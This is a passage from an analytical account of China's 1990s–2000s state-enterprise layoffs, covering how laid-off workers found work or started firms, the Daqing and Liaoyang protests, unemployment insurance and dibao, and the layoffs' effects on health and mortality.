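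Wage work was often no better. A woman who cleaned homes through the Women's Federation, an official body, earned 3.2 yuan an hour, nearly four times as much as the restaurant dishwasher Solinger interviewed. But in some months she worked only once and took home about 30 yuan. Three men who moved household appliances for a shop received 200 yuan for a month's work, while the shop's regular staff averaged more than 1,000. The men did not dare complain because they had no contract and the shop could dismiss them at any time. A clothing firm paid its new workers a low probationary wage for three months and then dismissed them.

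A few people did well. A 38-year-old man trained in accounting left his enterprise by choice in 1997 and became a manager in a former classmate's computer company. He earned more than before and said the enterprise was still holding his old post. He was younger than many laid-off workers and had a skill that private firms wanted.

Other laid-off workers had jobs that they hid to keep their benefits, so nobody has a reliable count of them. Giles notes that in a 2002 survey of 66 cities, a considerable share of people registered as unemployed were earning wages. Some of the 53 per cent counted as still jobless in the 2000 survey may also have had work they did not mention, particularly since the interviewers came from a government bureau.

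The Chinese government counts urban jobs both by asking employers and by surveying the population. The surveys find more workers, and by 2002 the difference had reached nearly 40 per cent of the urban workforce. These unrecorded workers included migrants from the countryside as well as city residents working off the books, so the difference is not a measure of how many laid-off workers had informal jobs.

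### Competition with rural migrants

Migrants had held many of these jobs. In the early 1990s about half the people working in Beijing's private sector had rural registration, according to research that Solinger cites. In 1998 a business federation in Wuhan looked at 50 large private firms, many of which had recently relied on migrants, and found that laid-off workers made up 42 per cent of their 6,286 employees. City governments also told employers to give laid-off workers priority.

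Researchers disagree about how directly laid-off workers competed with migrants. Giles thinks that the more than 100 million migrants may have pushed down pay in informal work. Lina Song found that the two groups mostly worked in different parts of the labour market, which she attributed partly to the priority rules and partly to laid-off workers' unsuitable skills and reluctance to change. The disagreement may reflect differences between kinds of job. Competition was probably strong in street trade and cleaning, where anyone could start, and weaker in construction and factory work, where employers wanted young people.

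Most migrants could not afford a long spell without work in the city, so they went back to their villages, but laid-off state workers had no farmland to return to.

### New firms

The most encouraging evidence is about people who started companies. Fang and colleagues used China's register of firms to study more than five million companies founded between 1993 and 2005. The register gives the birthplace of each firm's legal representative, whom the researchers treated as the founder.

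They measured how hard the layoffs had hit each province by the percentage fall in its state employment between 1995 and 2001. The fall averaged 27 per cent and ranged from 5 per cent in Tibet to 43 per cent in Heilongjiang. They then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how the number of new firms changed after 1998 among founders born in provinces with large cuts and among those born in provinces with small cuts. They grouped founders by birthplace because people can choose where to register a company, and more than 20 per cent of founders had set up their first firm outside their home province.

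After 1998, people from a province founded 7.5 per cent more firms a year, or about 2,050, for every extra 10 percentage points of state job cuts. Before 1998, the number of new founders followed similar trends in provinces with large and small cuts, which supports the comparison.

The new firms also performed slightly better if their founders came from provinces with larger job cuts. To separate the founder's ability from local conditions, the researchers compared companies registered in the same province whose founders came from different provinces. When job cuts in the founder's home province were 10 points higher, gross profit was 3.2 per cent higher and net income 4.0 per cent higher. The chance of surviving five years was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an overall survival rate of 45 per cent. In tax records from 2008 to 2015, the surviving firms also employed 0.56 per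 cent more people.

Fang and colleagues explain this by arguing that the security, housing and status of state jobs had kept some able people from starting businesses until the layoffs pushed them out. They also tested other explanations, such as cheaper labour and better connections, and found that none fully explained the result.

To check whether other changes in the provinces explained the results, the study also predicted each province's job cuts from its 1995 mix of industries and the national cuts in those industries. This method gave larger effects, including 14.5 per cent more firms for each 10 points. But it also implied that gross profit rose by 58 per cent, against 3.2 per cent in the main estimate. The large gap suggests that the predicted cuts may reflect other differences between provinces, so the smaller estimates are safer.

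The measure of layoffs also has a weakness, because it includes workers who kept their jobs when their factories were privatised. On this measure, Zhejiang, a coastal province with a strong private sector, is among the hardest-hit provinces and Hunan is among the least affected, even though Hunan had the fourth-highest layoff rate in the country in 1998. The study may therefore partly measure the effect of privatisation.

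### Why new firms do not describe the typical laid-off worker

The register does not show whether a founder had ever worked for the state or been laid off. Some founders were young people who would once have taken a state job and could no longer get one. The effects on performance were smallest for founders born before 1970, the group that included most laid-off workers, and larger for those born between 1971 and 1975. Founders born later did at least as well as those born between 1971 and 1975.

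The number of extra firms was also small compared with the number of layoffs. Applying the 7.5 per cent estimate to the average cut of 27 points gives about 0.7 million extra firms between 1998 and 2005. The estimate of 2,050 firms a year per province gives about 1.4 million. Even if a different laid-off worker had founded each one, the founders would be only 2 to 5 per cent of the roughly thirty million people laid off. These figures are rough, because comparing provinces cannot show how many firms would have appeared without any layoffs.

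These figures leave out the self-employed, who were far more numerous. At the end of 1999, about 60 million people worked in China's 31 million one-owner businesses. *Human capital and the re-employment of retrenchment labor in urban China*, a study of household surveys from 2002 and 2009, found that laid-off workers with more education were more likely to find a job but less likely to work for themselves. This suggests that self-employment was often a last resort for people employers did not want. The result is consistent with Fang and colleagues' findings, since a street stall is a very different business from a registered company.

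### What families lived on

Giles, Park and Cai (2003), in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, found that few people who left their jobs received public assistance and that most relied on private help to pay for daily needs, mainly from other members of their household. This help often came from a spouse's pay or a parent's pension.

This support kept many families out of poverty. In 1999, 4.6 per cent of people in the cities were poor by the measure Knight's team used. Among households with an unemployed member the figure was three times as high, at 14.6 per cent, but about 85 per cent of those households stayed above the line. Families protected themselves partly by spending less. Many urban households that counted as poor had incomes above the poverty line but spent less than that amount, in some cases because they were saving for emergencies. But lower spending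 also meant fewer customers for the stalls and shops that laid-off workers were opening.

Owning a home also let many families live on much less. When the government sped up housing privatisation in 1998, many bought their employer-provided flats at a deep discount. But the discount also discouraged people from moving to find work, because the rules often barred owners from reselling and a family that moved would have had to rent or buy at market prices. In the five-city survey, fewer than 1 per cent of laid-off residents had moved to their current city after losing their job.

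### How far growth created jobs

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and exports and the private sector grew quickly afterwards. This growth came too late for many laid-off workers. State enterprises had made their largest cuts between 1998 and 2001, and by 2002 the private sector had, in Giles's words, "only absorbed a fraction of displaced workers". Unemployment among urban residents was 11.1 per cent in 2002 and 9.9 per cent in 2004, but these figures come from surveys of different cities, so the fall may not be real. Even the 2004 rate was well above the level before the layoffs.

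Many of the new jobs also went to younger people. In 2001 the labour ministry surveyed urban labour exchanges, which had 2.2 million job seekers and 1.54 million vacancies, about seven jobs for every ten people. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Urban Job Survey Shows Supply Far Outstrips Demand* (2001), more than 70 per cent of the vacancies were for people aged 16 to 34. Over half required basic technical skills, which 48 per cent of the job seekers lacked. Most laid-off workers were over 35, so most vacancies were closed to them whatever their skills.

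People who lost their jobs during the boom did somewhat better. *The Costs of Worker Displacement in Urban Labor Markets of China* (Ge and Lehmann, 2013) covers job losses in 15 cities between 2003 and 2009, when market pressures caused more layoffs than government orders did. About two-thirds of displaced urban residents found work within a year, but the average time out of work was about 17 months. If the faster two-thirds took six months on average, the remaining third must have averaged more than three years. Those who returned to work earned 23 per cent less than similar people who had not lost a job.

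Rural migrants who lost their jobs in the same cities did not stay out of work longer or earn less afterwards. Some migrants who could not find work had probably gone home, so the survey missed them, but Ge and Lehmann doubt that this explains the whole difference. Growth created many jobs that migrants could take, but it helped older city residents who had spent their careers in state enterprises much less.

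Local growth mattered as well as national growth. Giles cites estimates from the 2000 census that unemployment was 8.9 per cent in cities without mining or other resource industries, and 15.5 per cent in cities whose mines or oilfields had run out. In five of these exhausted resource cities in the north-east, almost 17 per cent of people were poor in 2002, compared with 5.1 per cent across urban China. Laid-off workers there had the fewest local jobs to apply for, and the flats they had bought cheaply gave them a reason to stay.

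## Protest and the wider safety net, 1997 to 2008

Workers in the hardest-hit cities often lost their wages, allowances and pensions as well as their jobs, and many of them protested. In the same years the government extended unemployment insurance and a means-tested cash benefit to cities across the country. Researchers disagree about how much the protests contributed to this expansion.

### How many protests there were

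The Ministry of Public Security counts "mass incidents", a police category covering collective protests by any group, including farmers, teachers and students. *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class*, by the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, gives these national totals.

| Year | Mass incidents |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 8,700 |
| 1995 | 11,000 |
| 1997 | 15,000 |
| 1999 | 32,000 |
| 2003 | 58,000 |
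| 2004 | 74,000 |
| 2005 | 87,000 |

The total more than doubled between 1997 and 1999, when state enterprises were making their largest cuts. But it kept rising after the cuts had slowed, so laid-off workers cannot account for the whole increase. For 2003, Lee reports that 1.66 million active, retired and laid-off workers made up 46.9 per cent of three million participants. But 1.66 million is about 55 per cent of three million, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

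*Fighting for Harmony* (Wen 2009) cites much higher counts from a Hong Kong human rights group, which recorded 60,000 worker protests in 1998 and 100,000 in 1999. The 1999 figure is three times the police total for protests by all groups, not only workers, that year. The human rights group may have included small workplace disputes that the police ignored, or it may have exaggerated. Local officials also had reason to report fewer protests than took place. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than any single number.

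Most protests were small. Police in Liaoning province recorded 9,559 incidents between 2000 and 2002 with more than 830,000 participants, an average of about 87 per incident. Lee describes the state workers' actions as "protests of desperation", in which they occupied factories, marched and blocked roads. Rural migrants more often took employers to court.

Workers usually protested because they were owed money. According to the official trade unions, state and collective enterprises owed wages to 2.6 million workers in 1993 and 14 million in 2000. In July 2001, workers from a mining bureau in Jilin province blocked a railway for three days, and the local government then paid one month of back wages and the overdue allowances of laid-off staff. Human Rights Watch knew of no arrests and considers the case typical of the years before 2002.

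### Daqing: a broken agreement

The protests of spring 2002 were larger and lasted longer. In Daqing, the oil company had raised the insurance costs of the workers it bought out in 2000. On 12 February 2002 it announced that it would also stop paying their heating allowance. On 1 March about 3,000 former employees marched on its headquarters. They marched in the name of the new Daqing Petroleum Administration Bureau Retrenched Workers' Provisional Union Committee, although China allows no trade unions outside the official federation.

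By 4 March the crowd had grown to more than 50,000, according to China Labour Bulletin, though one participant put it at "well over 20,000". Some protesters blocked a train to Russia for half an hour to get the attention of foreign passengers, then left because they feared an accident. The protesters wanted the original terms restored, and some also wanted their jobs back. Leung (2002), in *The third wave of the Chinese labour movement in the post-Mao era*, reports that engineers, technicians and teachers were among them and that workers occupied the headquarters for more than a week.

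On 5 March company officials invited ten representatives inside, apparently to negotiate. Police detained all ten and released them three days later on condition that they stay away from Iron Man Square, where the protesters met. By mid-March about 800 paramilitary police were watching the square each day. The State Council sent an investigation team, whose leader told the crowd by loudspeaker that the contracts were legal and asked, "Why are people complaining now?"

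Police detained at least 60 people, and perhaps as many as 300, over the following months, mostly for short periods. The company also put pressure on the protesters through their relatives and former colleagues. It withheld the March bonus from current staff and blamed the demonstrations. The police suggested that employers make staff guarantee that their laid-off relatives would stay at home.

Workers planned to protest on 4 April, the grave-sweeping festival, in memory of Wang Jinxi, the model oil worker whom propaganda called the Iron Man. They meant to wear white flowers and resign from the Communist Party together, but China Labour Bulletin (2002) reported that they called off the protest. On 19 April police surrounded the square and took away twelve busloads of people.

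The protests continued despite this. A reported 20,000 people gathered on 13 May, and on 24 June more than 2,000 retired women demonstrated over company pensions of 50 yuan a month, according to China Labour Bulletin. Human Rights Watch says the authorities offered lump sums and temporary compromises, and had not formally charged anyone by the summer.

### Liaoyang: unpaid wages and a disputed bankruptcy

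Liaoyang, in Liaoning, was much poorer. Its spinning factory employed up to 120,000 people in the 1970s and 500 by 2002. Official figures for 2001 imply that 27 per cent of the city's workers were laid off, while the registered unemployment rate was 3.4 per cent.

The protests began at the Ferroalloy Factory, which had long failed to pay its workers' insurance contributions. From 1998 a small group of workers petitioned the party, the State Council, the courts and the labour ministry about unpaid wages and corrupt managers. In May 2000 workers blocked the main road to Shenyang, and police injured as many as fifty people while breaking up the protest.

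Managers put a bankruptcy plan to the workers' congress in October 2001. Police placed two plain-clothes officers with each of thirteen voting groups, and China Labour Bulletin's *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* (2003) reports that officials tore up opposing ballots. The plan passed. It offered 300 yuan a month to people with more than 30 years' service and 600 yuan per year of service to most others, but the managers kept few of its promises. More than 3,000 people had no job and were owed many months' wages. They elected about a dozen representatives of their own, including Yao Fuxin, a laid-off steelworker whose wife had worked at the factory.

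The demonstrations of March 2002 unfolded as follows:

1. On 11 March Gong Shangwu, a former mayor who headed the local legislature, told a television reporter that Liaoyang had no unemployed people. Workers marched that day and the next to demand their money and his resignation. Participants estimated the crowd at 17,000, including workers from several other factories.
2. On 12 March twelve senior officials met the workers' representatives and promised that the police would arrest nobody. A deputy mayor also promised 4.4 million yuan for back wages. The workers went home.
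3. On 17 March police secretly detained Yao. The next day around 30,000 people from some twenty factories marched to demand his release.
4. On 20 March police and paramilitary troops sealed off the streets, and only about 2,000 protesters reached the government offices. Police seized three more leaders, Xiao Yunliang, Pang Qingxiang and Wang Zhaoming.
5. At the end of March reports circulated that workers had received half their back wages, with the city contributing 2.6 million yuan.

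The city's contribution came to less than 900 yuan for each of the 3,000 workers. That could have covered only a small part of the debt to people who had gone up to two years without wages. Later in the year the authorities paid more of the arrears in instalments, repaid some medical bills and issued pension insurance cards.

After the arrests, Ferroalloy workers also demanded the four men's release. They kept returning to the government offices, sometimes in the hundreds and sometimes in the thousands. In November, between three and four thousand people from several factories protested.

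Officials changed their account of what the men had done. In June 2002 the official union federation told the annual conference of the International Labour Organization that they had burned cars. The chairman of the federation's own Liaoyang branch called this "sheer rumour". A local security official remembered only that protesters had taken all the steamed buns from the government canteen. In the indictment, prosecutors left out the claim about cars and accused Yao and Xiao of subversion, citing contacts with foreign journalists and with the banned China Democracy Party. Yao said he had attended some of the party's meetings in 1998 but had not joined.

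Prosecutors dropped the charges against Pang and Wang. In May 2003 the court sentenced Yao to seven years and Xiao to four. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2003) reported that the court convicted them without legal representation, although lawyers had defended them at the January trial after only a few days to prepare. The factory's former director, Fan Yicheng, had meanwhile received 13 years for smuggling and causing the loss of state property, which confirmed part of the workers' complaint.

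| | Daqing | Liaoyang |
|---|---|---|
| Main grievance | Company changed the buyout terms | Unpaid wages and benefits, corruption, a forced bankruptcy |
| Main target | The oil company | The city government |
| Largest reported crowd | Over 50,000 | About 30,000 |
| Duration | March to June 2002 | March to November 2002, with breaks |
| Money | Lump sums and temporary compromises | Part of the back wages, then instalments |
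| Treatment of leaders | At least 60 people detained, none formally charged by summer 2002 | Four arrested, two imprisoned |

### Why protest mostly stayed local

These protests never grew into a national movement, although tens of millions of people had similar complaints. The political scientist Feng Chen traces laid-off workers' protests to a combination of two conditions: people could no longer meet their basic needs, and they believed corrupt managers were to blame. Liaoyang fits this account closely. Daqing fits less well, since its residents had almost twice the national average urban income in 2000 and the protesters objected mainly to changes in an agreement they had signed. Some protesters there were close to poverty, but a shop owner who did not claim to be poor was just as angry. Chen's account is also better at explaining why people protested than why they did so factory by factory,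 since many Liaoyang factories had poverty and corruption for years before their workers marched together.

William Hurst puts more weight on region. He argues that layoffs, the jobs available afterwards and workers' expectations varied so much across China that people in Shanghai and Shenyang faced different struggles. This helps explain why the largest protests took place in the north-east, but the protests in Daqing and Liaoyang, both in that region, differed in their demands, targets and outcomes. The Daqing protest also spread through the oil industry. Oil workers demonstrated in Hebei and Xinjiang, and in September bought-out workers in Chongqing, in the south-west, began daily sit-ins over pension premiums and allowances, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Resisting Unfair Deals in China's State Enterprise Reform* (2002).

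Lee argues that the way the state divided responsibility kept protests separate. She calls the usual pattern "cellular activism", meaning protest by one workplace or by one group within it. Beijing had handed control of enterprises to local governments and managers, so workers blamed those governments and managers. Policy also gave different entitlements to laid-off workers, early retirees, pensioners and people from bankrupt firms. A former party secretary in Liaoyang told her that each group marched over its own unsettled claims. Some wanted a monthly allowance of 180 yuan, while some retired officials wanted the same pension as comrades who had joined the Communists earlier.

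Her account fits both cases best. In Liaoyang, workers from many factories could join together because they had the same opponent, the city government. Oil workers in different provinces had similar contracts because they belonged to the same national industry. The larger alliances formed where the same authority was responsible for the workers involved, and they extended little beyond those workers.

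Lee also argues that housing discouraged workers from protesting, because owning a cheap flat protected them from destitution and gave them a stake in the reforms. This is plausible, but the same housing estates also helped workers organise. In Fushun, a mining city in Liaoning, organisers recruited about 3,000 people by putting up anonymous posters in workers' quarters.

She disagrees with scholars who see the protests mainly as nostalgia for the socialist guarantee of a job. Workers did appeal to that guarantee, and in Liaoyang they carried a huge portrait of Mao and sang the Internationale. But their open letters also cited the constitution and the bankruptcy law, and leaflets in Daqing cited the trade union law. Claiming what the party had promised and what the law now gave them was safer than demanding a change of government. At his trial, Yao insisted that he supported the party.

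In *The Resistance of Chinese Laid-off Workers in the Reform Period*, Yongshun Cai (2002) argues that laid-off workers could act together repeatedly under an authoritarian government partly because officials often paid ordinary protesters, which made protest worthwhile. Officials also tried to divide workers and punished organisers, which made a larger movement difficult.

Officials used all three methods in both cities. In Daqing, the withheld bonuses set current staff against former colleagues, and a taxi driver told Human Rights Watch that he could not risk supporting the protest because he had two children to feed. In Liaoyang, the authorities paid part of the wages while prosecuting the leaders. But Yao's arrest at first drew more people into the streets, and turnout fell only after the police closed the roads, so the large number of police did as much to suppress the protest as fear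 of prison.

Laid-off workers also had little economic power because they could no longer slow production, and the authorities could usually wait for them to tire. When a mine in Fushun threatened 20,000 miners with layoffs in 1994, the miners slowed production until the provincial government withdrew the plan. In 2002, as many as 10,000 laid-off workers in the same city blocked the railway and the main road. Officials ended the protests by giving each participant 75 yuan and removing those who stayed.

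The difference in punishment between the two cities is harder to explain. Daqing had the larger crowd and an openly independent union, yet Liaoyang's leaders went to prison. Leung and China Labour Bulletin both point to the protests' targets, since Daqing's workers confronted a company while Liaoyang's demanded that a senior politician resign. Human Rights Watch adds that Daqing supplied 30 per cent of China's oil, so officials had reason not to provoke the oil workers who still had jobs. Liaoyang's leaders had also brought many factories together and spoken to foreign reporters. Any of these differences could have been decisive, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

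### Unemployment insurance after the centres

The government called its support for laid-off workers the "three lines" of protection: up to three years on the basic living allowance, up to two years on unemployment insurance, and then the minimum livelihood guarantee, known as *dibao*. As the centres closed, the living allowance ended and unemployment insurance took its place.

China Labour Bulletin's *Unemployment Reform* (2000) sets out the insurance rules of January 1999. Employers paid 2 per cent of their wage bill and workers 1 per cent of their wages. The length of benefit depended on how long a worker had contributed:

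| Years of contributions | Maximum benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 12 months |
| 5 to 10 | 18 months |
| 10 or more | 24 months |

The benefit had to be above the dibao line and below the local minimum wage, and was usually 60 to 70 per cent of that wage. It took no account of family size, so it could leave a household with no other earner in poverty. People who moved to another district lost it, which discouraged them from looking for work elsewhere.

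Coverage was the larger problem. The labour ministry, using reports from enterprises, said 97 million workers were contributing to unemployment insurance in November 1998, but when a government research institute asked employed household heads in 11 cities, only 18 per cent said they had cover. Some may not have known their employer paid for them. But by another estimate, only 28 per cent of the registered unemployed were receiving benefit in 1998. Laid-off workers whose enterprises had not contributed could leave a re-employment centre with no right to insurance, and then had only dibao.

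### Dibao

Dibao tops up a household's income to a poverty line that each city sets. It requires no contributions. In June 2005 the average line was 154 yuan per person a month, about a ninth of the average urban worker's monthly income in 2004. At that level, the line for a family of three would be 462 yuan, so a family with an income of 300 yuan would be entitled to 162 yuan. If someone in the family then earned another 100 yuan, the benefit would fall to 62 yuan and the family would be no better off.

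Shanghai started the scheme in 1993, and the central government required every city to adopt it by autumn 1999. The number of recipients grew about elevenfold between 1998 and 2002 and then levelled off. The figures come from China Labour Bulletin and from Solinger's *China's Old Working Class*.

| Date | Urban recipients (million) |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.84 |
| 2002 | About 20 |
| 2004 | About 22 |
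| June 2005 | 21.88 |
| 2009 | 23.5 |
| 2019 | 8.6 |

Around 14 million of the 20 million dibao recipients in 2002 were laid-off workers or other unemployed people. Dibao had become the main public support for many whom the centres and unemployment insurance had failed. It also reached people the centres had never admitted, because it did not depend on a former employer's records.

Even so, dibao missed most poor households. The economist Martin Ravallion found that 7.7 per cent of registered city residents had incomes below their local line in 2004, but only 28.6 per cent of them received dibao. About 43 per cent of recipients had incomes above the line. Solinger reports frequent complaints that officials favoured friends and relatives. Part of the mismatch may also arise because officials considered possessions such as computers and mobile phones as well as income.

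Many recipients could not live on the benefit. In a 2007 study of 1,209 people in six cities, only 3 to 7 per cent felt it covered their basic needs. The people Solinger interviewed often struggled to pay for medicine. One woman in Beijing, whose household received 690 yuan a month, spent 100 to 200 yuan of it on medical costs.

Dibao recipients could also lose money by working. A 42-year-old man in Chongqing earned 500 yuan from four months of odd jobs but lost 840 yuan in dibao because he had to wait to reapply, and he concluded that he was better off not working. The loss came partly from the top-up formula and partly from the waiting period, which the city could have shortened at little cost.

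Solinger argues that leaders intended dibao to keep people quiet, not to lift them out of poverty, and calls it a "tranquiliser" in *The Precarity of Layoffs and State Compensation*. She points out that the average dibao line in the largest cities fell from 20.5 per cent of the mean wage in 1998 to 10.3 per cent in 2007. Combined urban and rural spending on dibao was 0.25 per cent of GDP in 2009, against an average of 1.6 per cent for similar programmes in other developing countries.

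These figures show that the benefit was small, but they are weaker evidence of motive. A line that follows the price of necessities will fall behind wages whenever wages grow quickly, whatever the government wants. Solinger describes her international comparison as impressionistic. Her case is strongest on the later cuts. The government attributed the fall in recipients to laid-off workers reaching pension age or family members finding work, but a survey of 16,000 dibao households from 2013 to 2015 found too few new pensioners to account for the whole fall.

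### Tax relief, loans and public jobs

Cash support did not meet the demands of protesters who wanted jobs. In September 2002, six months after the marches in Daqing and Liaoyang, the party's Central Committee and the State Council announced new re-employment measures. Laid-off workers who started small businesses could get relief from several taxes for up to three years. Companies that hired enough laid-off workers also received tax relief. Local governments set up guarantee funds so that banks would make small loans, usually of about 20,000 yuan, to people without collateral.

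The tax measures were better designed than those of the 1990s. Relief on profits had not helped firms that made none, but the new package also covered business tax, which firms owed on their sales, so a street trader or repair shop could benefit before it made a profit. Laid-off workers who wanted to trade also often lacked starting capital, which the loans could provide.

Local governments paid for public-service jobs such as cleaning, security and neighbourhood maintenance for people whom employers were unlikely to hire. Officials gave priority to the "40-50" group, women over 40 and men over 50. Training alone would not have helped this group much, because most advertised vacancies at the time were for people under 35. The public jobs gave them work, but only for as long as local governments paid for it.

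### The Labour Contract Law

The Labour Contract Law, in force from January 2008, changed the rules for future dismissals. Wen writes that the government passed it partly to prevent a repeat of the mass unemployment and management corruption of the 1990s. The law requires written contracts and gives workers a right to an open-ended contract after ten years with one employer or, in most cases, after two fixed-term contracts. It also entitles most people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own to one month's pay for each year of service, the same basic formula that employers had often ignored during the buyouts.

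The law also sets conditions for mass dismissals, which it defines as cutting at least 20 people or 10 per cent of the staff. An employer must explain the plan to the union or to all staff 30 days in advance and report it to the labour authorities. Serious business difficulty is one permitted reason. Another is a change of production, a major technological innovation or a change in business methods, but only if the employer still needs to cut staff after changing their contracts. Employers may not use these rules to dismiss someone who has worked for them for 15 years and is within five years of pension age. This protection would have made it much harder for an enterprise of the 1990s to remove such workers.

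Conservative critics argued that the law would make firms inefficient and drive some into bankruptcy, leading to more job losses. Its defenders on the left replied that it encouraged firms to compete through better technology, since it allowed job cuts after real innovation. The financial crisis tested the law within a year. Employers reportedly laid off ten million workers between November 2008 and January 2009, and many factories closed without official intervention. The State Council urged firms to keep their staff, and some provinces required approval for layoffs of 40 or more. Some employers sent workers home and promised to call them back, much as state enterprises had done.

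### Did protest build the safety net?

The clearest gains from protest were local payments. Liaoyang's officials had ignored petitions since 1998 but promised funds for back wages one day after the first large march. Workers in Jilin and Fushun also received payments immediately after blocking railways. These payments settled specific debts but created no lasting right to support.

Protest's effect on national policy is less certain. In May 1998 party leaders called an emergency conference on laid-off workers, which led to the national order to set up re-employment service centres. Researchers usually attribute this response to unrest and to the discovery that some three million laid-off workers had received nothing. Solinger (2007), in *Xiagang and the Geometry of Urban Political Patronage in China*, accepts that leaders feared disorder but suggests that they also wanted to compensate a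 favoured part of the working class. Officials told her repeatedly that the government could not let people starve. The programme's restriction to state workers fits her reading, but it is also consistent with fear of protest, because state workers were the group most likely to blame the government.

Dibao began before the protests of the late 1990s, so they can't have caused it. Shanghai started its scheme in 1993, and by 1995 the minister of civil affairs was recommending trials elsewhere, partly to strengthen the legitimacy of the government and the party. Protest could still explain why the scheme spread and grew so quickly. A provincial official who had managed it for ten years told Solinger in 2011 that its purpose was to cover laid-off workers.

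The rapid growth of dibao up to 2002 also has a simpler explanation. Workers who entered the centres in 1998 reached the three-year limit in 2001, and many of them had no unemployment insurance. Millions of people would have qualified for dibao at about that time even if nobody had protested. In 2002, 20 million people were already receiving it, so much of the expansion must have been under way before the spring protests. Layoffs increased both protest and poverty, so benefits that expanded because of poverty can look like a response to protest.

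A convincing test would compare cities with similar job losses and check whether dibao grew faster in those with more protest. National totals cannot show this, but they do count against the idea that dibao kept the country peaceful overall. Police recorded 58,000 mass incidents in 2003 and 87,000 in 2005, while the number of dibao recipients hardly changed. Many of the later protesters were farmers and migrants, whom urban dibao did not cover.

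## Effects on health, death rates and families, measured up to 2025

Laid-off workers in China were more likely to fall ill and to die early than similar people who kept their jobs. By one preliminary estimate, their death rate over the next two decades was one and a half times that of other state workers. The layoffs also seem to have harmed some people who never lost a job, including elderly parents and the sons of workers who feared losing theirs. The evidence that the layoffs did harm is good, but there is much less evidence on the size of the harm, because most studies use the same two surveys and small samples.

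### The layoffs as a natural experiment

People in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs, so comparing the employed with the unemployed does not show how job loss affects health. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, an event that people did not choose and that affects some of them almost at random. The state layoffs look like one because government policy caused them. In an early draft of *The Shattered “Iron Rice Bowl”*, Kong, Osberg and Zhou add that the hardest-hit provinces were those where planners had placed heavy industry long before, often near mineral deposits and gas fields. Household registration also kept most families from moving away.

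Most of the data come from two surveys. The China Health and Nutrition Survey has tracked the same households every few years since 1989. The China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study has interviewed people aged 45 and over since 2011, and in 2014 it collected their full work histories.

Layoffs were least like a lottery within each enterprise. Policy largely set the number of layoffs, but managers chose the people and may have picked those who were often ill. Many studies use a fixed-effects model, which compares each person's health before and after a layoff and so removes the effect of differences that never change, such as a childhood illness. The model does not correct for health that was already getting worse when managers drew up the list. It is also little use for studying deaths, which cannot be measured repeatedly in the same person.

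The survey measures of layoffs are also crude. Yang, for example, counts people as laid off if they worked for the state or a large collective in one round of the nutrition survey and had lost that job by the next. This can include people who resigned or retired. It can also miss people who found new work between rounds, which would make layoffs look more harmful than they were.

Two other problems could make the harm look smaller than it was. The retirement survey began about a decade after the largest layoffs, so it misses people who had already died. If the layoffs killed some of the workers they hurt most, the survivors look healthier than the whole group. And if the fear of losing a job damaged the health of workers who kept theirs, comparing laid-off workers with them understates the harm.

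### Death rates

Qian Song, a gerontologist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, has led most of the research on deaths among laid-off workers. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, used the nutrition survey to study 3,494 state-enterprise workers between 1991 and 2015. They found that at any moment laid-off workers were one and a half times as likely to die as the others (a hazard ratio of 1.50). The ratio was 2.52 for people who lost their jobs at ages 30 to 39 and 1.77 at ages 40 to 50.

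The managers' choices may account for part of the difference, so the analysis does not establish that job loss caused the deaths, as Song and Lim say it does. The estimate is also imprecise. The overall result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5 per cent of the time. If it only just met that threshold, the plausible range for the ratio runs from about 1.0 (no effect) to about 2.25. The ratio for people in their forties was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

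These figures come from a conference abstract and are preliminary. The full study, *Impact of layoffs on mortality and physical health in transitional China 1989–2015* (Song, Lim and colleagues, 2025), starts two years earlier and also covers physical health. Results by age are especially likely to change between an abstract and an article, as they did in the team's work on diet. *The Effects of Losing a Secure Job on Health Behaviors*, a 2022 abstract by Song, Lim and Zhang, found that diets became less varied only among people who lost their jobs at 35 or younger. The 2024 article, *The impact of layoffs on dietary and drinking behaviors* (Song, Lim and colleagues), found the largest decline among mid-career workers.

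### From a hazard ratio to deaths per thousand

A hazard ratio compares death rates, so calculating the number of extra deaths also requires a baseline death rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 workers who kept their jobs died within 20 years, a survival rate of 0.9. If laid-off workers died at 1.5 times the rate of those workers throughout, their survival rate would be 0.9 raised to the power 1.5, or 0.854. About 146 in 1,000 would have died, 46 more than among those who kept their jobs.

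The table applies the same method to the two age groups. The death rates for people who kept their jobs are round numbers assumed for the example.

| Age at layoff | Hazard ratio | Deaths per 1,000 in 20 years, job kept (assumed) | Deaths per 1,000, laid off | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.50 | 100 | 146 | 46 |
| 30–39 | 2.52 | 50 | 121 | 71 |
| 40–50 | 1.77 | 100 | 170 | 70 |

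The ratio is much higher for the younger age group, but few people die in their thirties and forties, so on these assumptions the two groups have almost the same number of extra deaths. Across the plausible range for all ages, the layoffs would have caused between zero and 111 extra deaths per 1,000.

### How this compares with the United States

The standard American estimate comes from Sullivan and von Wachter, who matched Pennsylvania men's quarterly earnings records to death records and followed the men for up to 20 years after a mass layoff (*Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, 2007). The published version, *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), found that death rates rose by 50 to 100 per cent just after displacement and were still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. If that increase lasted for life, a worker displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

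Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether firms had simply laid off their least healthy workers. They compared the death rate of everyone employed by a downsizing firm, including those who stayed, with that of workers elsewhere. Choosing the least healthy workers for layoffs would not by itself have raised the death rate of the firm's whole workforce, but that rate did rise. The Chinese surveys sample households, so they include too few people from any one enterprise to repeat this test.

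The Chinese estimate is much larger. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so someone with a hazard ratio of 1.5 has the death rate of a person nearly five years older. If the higher rate lasted for life, it would shorten life expectancy by about four years. By the same rule, the long-run American increase of 10 to 15 per cent gives 1.1 to 1.6 years, close to the published figure.

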